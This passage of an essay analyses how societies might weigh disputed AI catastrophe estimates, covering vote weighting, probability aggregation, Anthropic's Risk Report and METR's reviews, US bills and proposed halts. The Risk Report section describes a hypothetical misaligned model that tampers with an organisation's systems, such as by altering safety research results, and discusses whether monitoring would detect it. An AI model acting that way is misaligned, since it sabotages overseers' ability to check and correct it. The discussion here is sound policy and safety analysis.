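Blume and colleagues take a less demanding approach, identifying the probabilities at which a restriction on markets would make people better off. They think there is a strong initial case for the restriction if those probabilities cover a large part of the range. In the AI vote, halting is better across 81 per cent of the range from 0.1 to 25 per cent on a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 0.1 to 1 per cent is as big a step as going from 1 to 10, halting is better across only 30 per cent of the range, so the choice of scale could decide the case when estimates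 are this far apart.

### Bounds on influence

Judging by every estimate is more useful for setting the weights of people's votes. The investor would gain 30 from success and the citizen 1, and each has 100 to lose. If votes are weighted by gross exposure (expected gains plus expected losses), the investor has between 1.8 and 27 times the citizen's weight at every risk estimate from 0.1 to 25 per cent.

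Net stakes give no such bounds. Both people break even at risks inside this range, so the ratio between their weights can take any value.

The gross bounds are also surprisingly stable. Widening the range to run from one in a million to 37 per cent, roughly the spread in the 2022 forecasting tournament without its most extreme answers, moves them only to 1.5 and 30. Even if every probability from zero to certainty counted, the investor would have between 1 and 30 times the citizen's weight. Someone who exaggerates the risk can therefore do little to shift the bounds. The bounds are much looser for a person who would gain nothing, because her gross exposure falls to zero as the risk does.

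Suppose the investors vote to go ahead and the citizens vote to halt. In a community of 100, the citizens win by every estimate between 0.1 and 25 per cent if there are 3 investors or fewer, and the investors win by every estimate in that range if there are 36 or more. In either case, a government could announce the result without choosing an estimate. With the earlier example's 10 investors and 90 citizens, the winner changes at a ratio of 9, so somebody still has to choose an estimate.

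Averaging the bounds doesn't avoid the choice, because the winner depends on the type of average. The investors win at the arithmetic mean of 1.8 and 27, which is about 14.6, but the citizens win at the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is about 7.1.

### Is any single figure neutral?

The alternative is to agree on one probability before weighing anybody's interests. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) tentatively concludes that a society should combine people's beliefs first, separately from their preferences. This would at least stop people from letting what they stand to gain shape their arguments about the risk. But the obvious ways of choosing the probability lead to different results.

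The table shows what several figures would imply for the project worth 5 to everyone and for the vote between 10 investors and 90 citizens. The weights are based on gross exposure.

| Figure | Better option if success is worth 5 to all | Investor's weight ÷ citizen's | Winner, 10 investors against 90 citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' estimate, 0.1% | Go ahead | 27 | Investors |
| Geometric mean, 1.6% | Go ahead | 12 | Investors |
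| Arithmetic mean, 12.6% | Halt | 2.9 | Citizens |
| Concerned voters' estimate, 25% | Halt | 1.8 | Citizens |
| Even chance, 50% | Halt | 1.3 | Citizens |
| No figure, equal votes | (not applicable) | 1 | Citizens |

The two means give opposite answers in both decisions. (The geometric mean of the two sides' chances of survival is 86.6 per cent, which doesn't add up to 100 with the 1.6. Rescaling the pair so that they do gives a risk of 1.8 per cent, the figure in the worked vote.)

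The 2004 theorem supports the arithmetic mean. But *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group must use the geometric mean if it also wants to update its beliefs rationally as evidence arrives.

Suppose that new evidence is ten times as likely if the project is heading for catastrophe as it would be otherwise. A sceptic who updates correctly goes from 0.1 to 1 per cent, and a concerned voter from 25 to 77. The arithmetic mean of their new estimates is 39 per cent. But if they had averaged their original estimates to get 12.6 per cent and then updated that, they would have reached 59. The rescaled geometric mean comes to about 15 per cent whether they average or update first. This consistency is an advantage for an official figure that a government expects to revise, though it matters less for a decision that people can make only once.

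Mongin's objection applies to the arithmetic mean, and more broadly to any method that keeps the group's figure within the range of its members' estimates. Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones, look at it and put it back. Neither sees what the other drew. They are then asked whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. Each has drawn a white ball and thinks the other probably drew a black one, so both say the total is probably odd. An observer who understands the set-up can infer from their answers that both balls were white and the total is therefore even, but an average of their estimates would still make an odd total probable.

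Similarly, if two AI researchers had each seen a different warning sign and each put the risk at 10 per cent, someone who knew about both signs might put it much higher. Mongin notes that in his example the problem disappears once the two people hear each other's answers. The sceptics and concerned experts who spent eight weeks arguing in 2023 had shared a good deal of their evidence, so the objection applies less to them than to strangers answering a survey.

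Averaging also requires deciding how to weight the estimates. The 12.6 per cent figure weights the two sides equally. If each person is weighted equally instead, the arithmetic mean of the estimates held by 19 concerned voters and 81 sceptics is 4.83 per cent, barely above the break-even point of 4.76 per cent. The geometric mean falls to about 0.3 per cent.

The arithmetic mean is sensitive to a few very high estimates, while the geometric mean is sensitive to very low ones. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and seven people in the 2022 tournament gave that estimate.

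Giving two unknown outcomes the same chance, 50 per cent each, does not avoid these problems, because the figure depends on how one divides up the outcomes. If the possibilities are extinction, permanent disempowerment and a good future, equal chances make extinction one in three and a bad outcome two in three. In the worked vote, 50 per cent is also twice the highest estimate, and it would be hard to justify as neutral to the sceptics, who think the risk is 500 times lower.

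### The case for equal weights

Giving everybody the same weight avoids choosing a probability, but it doesn't match most people's estimates of their stakes. The investor and the citizen have equal gross exposure only if catastrophe is certain, and equal net stakes when its probability is about 13 per cent. On any estimate between 0.1 and 25 per cent, the investor has the greater gross exposure, so someone who measures stakes that way and accepts the proportionality principle can't regard equal votes as a neutral way of applying that principle.

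A defender of equal votes could answer that she isn't trying to measure stakes, perhaps because she thinks the measurements are too unreliable to use. This is reasonable, but it gives up the proportionality principle for this decision, and it has a drawback when stakes really are unequal. In the Cambridge housing example, the renters who might lose their homes would be outvoted if everyone had an equal vote.

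The remaining arguments for equal votes are practical. Everybody knows the rule in advance and can check the count, and nobody gets a heavier vote by misstating what she believes. A fixed official figure has some of the same advantages, if people can also agree on what each person stands to gain and lose. An average of people's stated estimates is just as easy to calculate, but it gives them a reason to exaggerate.

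A fixed figure would still favour somebody, so investors and citizens would fight over it much as they would over the project. But they would at least have to fight openly and before the vote, and neither group could gain weight afterwards by overstating or understating its worry.

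## Whose risk estimates count in AI decisions today

Companies and officials decide every few months whether to build or release a more powerful AI model, and somebody's judgement of the danger affects each decision. How much a judgement matters depends on how much power the person making it has to act on it, and on what happens by default when experts disagree. No government weights votes on AI by what people have at stake.

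### A company's report on its own models

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the danger from the company's own models as they stood on 15 July. One part covers misalignment, meaning AI systems acting on aims their developers didn't intend. It considers a model that has access to an organisation's computer systems and tampers with them in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic claims that its models probably can't misbehave much without its monitoring detecting it. Since it has not seen severe misbehaviour of this kind, it infers that severe misalignment is probably absent. It adds that monitoring would probably catch most of what it had missed.

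The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic now calls this risk low, up from very low in February, but neither rating is a probability. In the worked vote, a citizen who would gain 1 from success and lose 100 in a catastrophe would still want to go ahead if "low" meant one in 1,000, but not if it meant one in 50.

Anthropic also had its AI model Claude review the assessment. This may have caught some mistakes, but the review would be least trustworthy if the models were misaligned.

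METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, has also reviewed the report's argument (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

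Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

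They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which makes a finding of low risk less informative. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and that the tests never give a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent if the tests catch nine dangerous models in ten, but only to about 5 per cent if they catch half.

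The reason for calling the risk low also matters for the next model. An assurance based on good monitoring might still hold as models improve, but one based on their limited abilities won't. Anthropic and its reviewers could therefore agree that July's models pose little risk and disagree sharply about the next year's.

METR later got much more access, including a private version of the report and much other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

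METR's greater access did not extend to the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) includes METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, since a faster race might itself be dangerous, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR, much as the residents of Happyville had to trust their director.

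Anthropic decides whether to carry on, though METR can publish its doubts. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the campaigner Nathan Calvin about the company's current safety policy. Calvin says it has dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk, even if other developers keep going. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A more alarming risk estimate would therefore not automatically make Anthropic slow down or stop.

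Amodei also argues that Anthropic can raise safety standards across the industry far more effectively if its models are among the best. If he is right, carrying on has a benefit that an ordinary citizen may not have counted. But that benefit also makes the company willing to accept more risk, so Anthropic and a citizen could agree on the risk estimate and still disagree about what to do.

This arrangement is like the expert-estimate rule, except that the expert who estimates the risk also makes the decision. METR's role is closer to that of Gryphon Scientific, the firm that assessed gain-of-function research. METR is independent of the developer's staff but depends on the developer for its evidence.

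### Three proposals in Congress

The US government already has some say over advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the Trump administration in effect approves advanced models before release, and that a White House body has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also compare three proposals, none of them law as of 4 December 2026, that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government legal power to block dangerous models.

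| Proposal | Who would test models | What officials could do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

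The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three proposals. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original July version, which had sponsors from both parties and would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised it, and Jay Obernolte, her Republican partner on the original, has not formally joined the new version. Targeted News Service carried Senator Adam Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, but it is the only one of the three that currently has backers in both parties.

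All three resemble the expert-estimate rule because specialists would examine a model and officials would act on the findings. But to decide that a model is "unacceptably dangerous", the standard Hashim and colleagues describe for the SAFE AI Act draft, an official must judge both how likely a catastrophe is and whether the model's benefits justify that risk. Two officials who agree that the risk is 2 per cent may disagree on the second question. The expert-estimate rule leaves that question to voters, who each have their own gains and losses. Under these proposals, an official would answer both questions for everybody, and people who disagreed would have to wait for an election.

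When the evidence is unclear, the proposals can lead to opposite results even if the same experts assess it. Suppose everybody would gain 5 from a model, so that they break even at a risk of 4.8 per cent, and tests can't show whether the model's risk is above or below that figure. Regulators can keep the model off the market if it needs approval first, as under the MONITOR Act, but its developer can release it if officials have to justify a halt.

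In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". This power might suit a model attacking computer networks, but it suits a 3 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 less well, because that danger, though serious, may not be immediate. The draft's other powers could cover slower dangers, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most would take effect only after 18 months.

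The stage at which officials can intervene also matters. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. A licence required only for release would not have applied to it, even though the misalignment that Anthropic and METR assessed could do damage inside the company. The draft SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well as before release.

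None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a state whose officials were more worried than federal officials could add its own restrictions. If developers found it too expensive to build separate versions, the most cautious large state might in practice set the limit for everyone. Like the own-estimate rule, this would give more influence to higher risk estimates, but the estimates would be those of one state's officials.

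Legislators mostly don't offer their own estimates. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) bases his case on warnings from AI experts and industry executives, and describes himself as far from an expert. Brighouse and Fleurbaey thought experts should gain influence in roughly this way, by persuading people who have votes. But the executives Schiff cites run the companies he wants to regulate, and they have their own views about the regulation.

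Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that it would be much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz finds it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but Calvin complains that it seems to set a very high bar for officials who want to block a model. Raising the standard of proof has much the same effect as lowering the official risk estimate, but it attracts less attention because nobody has to say that the danger is small.

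### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 a group of researchers and public figures published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people later signed. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and there is "strong public buy-in". Unlike the bills in Congress, it makes the public's judgement a separate condition for lifting the prohibition.

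Both conditions must hold, so the prohibition stays if either group is split. The Statement gives no percentages, but suppose a broad consensus means 90 per cent of scientists and strong buy-in means two-thirds of the public. Then slightly more than a tenth of scientists, or slightly more than a third of the public, could keep the prohibition in place against the wishes of everyone else. A sceptical majority in either group could not end it alone.

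Scientists who think superintelligence would be safe therefore have to persuade nearly all their colleagues, and they seem far from doing so. Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and concerned experts in 2023 barely changed either side's views. Unless new evidence is much more persuasive than that discussion, the prohibition could last a very long time. Its supporters would probably answer that nobody should build superintelligence while a tenth of the people who understand it best expect disaster.

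The earlier cases show the effect of requiring public buy-in. If the residents of Happyville had been voting on superintelligence, their fear alone would have kept the prohibition in place, even if the experts had been unanimous. Judging by the poll Ellis mentioned, the collider would also have failed to win public buy-in.

The two conditions are partly dependent. Most people can't judge for themselves whether engineers could control a superintelligence, so a split among scientists would probably make the public hesitate too. If the public relied entirely on scientists, its condition would add little protection, because the public would be wrong whenever the scientists were.

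A public that expected no benefit from AI could keep the prohibition in place for that reason alone, but expecting a large benefit would not be enough to lift it. A patient who expects AI to save her life may think a 25 per cent risk worth taking. Even if the whole public agreed with her, the prohibition would remain until the scientists' condition was met, and that condition concerns safety, not whether the gain is worth the danger.

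### A halt justified by a 10 per cent risk

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe how such a prohibition might work. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, and they think developers are not on course to solve the alignment problem in time. But they don't ask readers to share that view. They say many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that even this is unacceptable, because governments impose strict precautions on nuclear and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

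Expert opinion supports this less firmly than they suggest. In one survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpasses humans at every task. So most respondents gave a lower figure, and all the estimates assumed that such AI would arrive. A lower figure might still be enough for the argument, because even at 1 per cent the danger would be far greater than those that governments already regulate strictly.

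The comparison with nuclear power leaves out AI's possible benefits. If the only choice were between building superintelligence now, at a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and never building it, anyone who counted catastrophe as a loss of 100 and success as a gain of more than about 11 would want to build it. The gain is about 5 under Jones's middle assumption, but about 41 with faster growth and halved mortality.

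The agreement would only postpone superintelligence, though potentially for decades. If it lowered the risk from 10 to 2 per cent, a person who valued success at 41 would expect to gain 26.9 from going ahead now and up to 38.2 from waiting. She would be better off waiting unless the delay made her lose more than about 28 per cent of the benefit. A 20-year-old might lose less than that, but an 80-year-old would probably lose nearly all of the benefit, so people who agreed about the risk and the benefits could still disagree about the halt.

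Under the agreement, governments would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would have to approve and monitor those that use more than 10²². The upper limit is slightly below the amount used to train several well-known models of 2025. Governments would track specialised AI chips, and anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 leading chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Governments would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by other routes.

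Scher and colleagues chose cautious limits because, they write, nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and setting the limits too high would be far worse than setting them too low. They don't derive the limits from the 10 per cent estimate, which matters less to the result than this further rule about what to do in doubt.

The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, which other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues say this arrangement reflects who has the power to make a halt work, and that having few decision-makers would keep the agreement flexible. Both points seem right, but the two countries have only about a fifth of the world's people. Everyone else could die in the same catastrophe, and people in poor countries might gain the most from successful AI. Yet the risk estimates of people outside the two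 countries would count only if one of the two governments chose to consider them.

### Are the probabilities good enough to use?

A government that halted AI development because of a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe would have to explain where the figure came from. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that it couldn't. They object to governments using such forecasts, not to people making them. In their view, a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They then consider how a forecaster might justify a number to a sceptic.

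One way to estimate risk is to look at past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers in the same city. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think these help predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

People can also estimate a risk by calculating it from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid, although no human has seen one hit, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

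That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which she might support with a good record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show whether she exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another who also knows it but never gives an estimate below 1 per cent. Even with the scoring method that best distinguishes them, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be confident which was better.

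That number is so large because their forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. A test made up of rare events would be much faster. If a forecaster gave 1 per cent to each of 1,000 unrelated events, about ten of them should happen, and if none did, she would almost certainly be overestimating the risks. Such a test would not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection, that someone who judges ordinary rare events well may be no good at judging the risk of extinction.

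They also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. A common scoring method also encourages forecasters to err upwards, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens. Nobody could impose that penalty after an extinction, so it can affect these forecasts only through habit. The authors set aside reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their figures first.

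They advise rejecting restrictions on AI development and choosing policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

### Refusing a number still sets a weight

But this advice lets an estimate near zero block a policy, because it requires the policy to help even if the risk is negligible. Suppose a safety rule makes everyone worse off by 0.2 but brings a benefit of 0.1 whatever the risk, perhaps through better protection against hackers. It also halves the chance of a catastrophe. If people would gain 5 from success and lose 100 in a catastrophe, the rule is worth having at any risk above about 0.2 per cent. The superforecasters' median estimate in 2022 was 0.38 per cent, so the rule would be good even by the less worried side's estimate. It would still fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because it does more harm than good if the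 risk is negligible.

If a government weights votes by people's stakes but leaves out catastrophe because nobody can estimate its risk, the weights depend only on what people would gain, as they would if the official risk estimate were zero. The government could avoid this by giving everyone an equal vote, but it would still be deciding how much people's exposure to the danger should count.

In a related objection, a reader commenting on their essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make extinction more likely if the forecasts are so unreliable. The reader suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high. Requiring both would be close to the belief-neutral test, which doesn't settle most of the disputed questions.

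Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their rule is about justifying the use of power, not measuring anyone's stake. A state that forbids a company to train a model uses force against it, they could say, and so owes it reasons it could accept. This is a serious argument, but a company that builds something that might kill its neighbours also imposes a risk on them without their agreement. If the neighbours are owed reasons too, the burden of proof doesn't fall only on people who want restrictions.

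Another comment on the essay raises a problem for everyone who uses these forecasts. A stake is the difference between two options, but a person's overall estimate of AI risk already includes what she expects governments to do. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk would be 1 per cent with strict regulation and 21 per cent with none, and that strict regulation has an 80 per cent chance of happening and no regulation a 20 per cent chance. Her overall estimate is 5 per cent. An official who heard that figure might decide that regulation was unnecessary, although the forecaster thinks it would lower the risk by 20 percentage points.

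Risk estimates probably depend on how forecasters expect society to respond to the danger. The sceptics in the 2023 project gave low figures partly because they expected such a response. If a government relied on their estimate as a reason not to respond, it would undermine one of the assumptions behind it. To measure the stakes of a decision, forecasters would have to give a separate probability of catastrophe for each option, and the usual surveys don't collect these.

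### Letting the public judge the risk

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, object more to the narrowness of the group that produces risk estimates than to the estimates themselves. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the most influential way of studying extinction ties it to contested ideas about technological progress and the value of very large future populations. Few people hold these ideas, and those who do are not typical of the people whose survival is in question. Cremer and Kemp think that letting such a group define the danger for everyone is undemocratic, and that wider deliberation would lead to better judgements.

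The argument is strongest where estimates depend on values. Technical skill gives nobody special authority to decide whether permanent disempowerment counts as a catastrophe, or whether losing a distant future matters as much as losing people alive today. The argument is weaker for the probability of catastrophe. A representative group of citizens has no better way than anybody else to find out whether engineers can control a superintelligence, and Porter and Gibbons would add that voters have little reason to study such questions.

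A citizens' assembly could answer part of that objection. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery, give them time to hear and question experts, and ask them for recommendations. This gives members more reason than voters have to study the subject. But the organisers also choose the witnesses, and an assembly that heard mainly from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security would probably reach a higher estimate than one that heard mainly from superforecasters. The format of the question could matter too, since the public's answers in 2022 were far lower when people were asked for odds instead of percentages.

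An assembly might do better to decide how much risk is acceptable and leave experts to estimate the risk. This would fit Adrian Kent's suggestion that, for physics experiments, people should agree on an acceptable risk before anyone assesses the actual one. How much this helped would depend on the limit the assembly chose. If it accepted a 5 per cent risk of extinction this century, the median estimates from AI experts (3 per cent) and superforecasters (0.38 per cent) in 2022 would both be below the limit, and a government wouldn't have to choose between them. If it accepted 1 per cent, the government would have to choose, because only the superforecasters' estimate would be below the limit.
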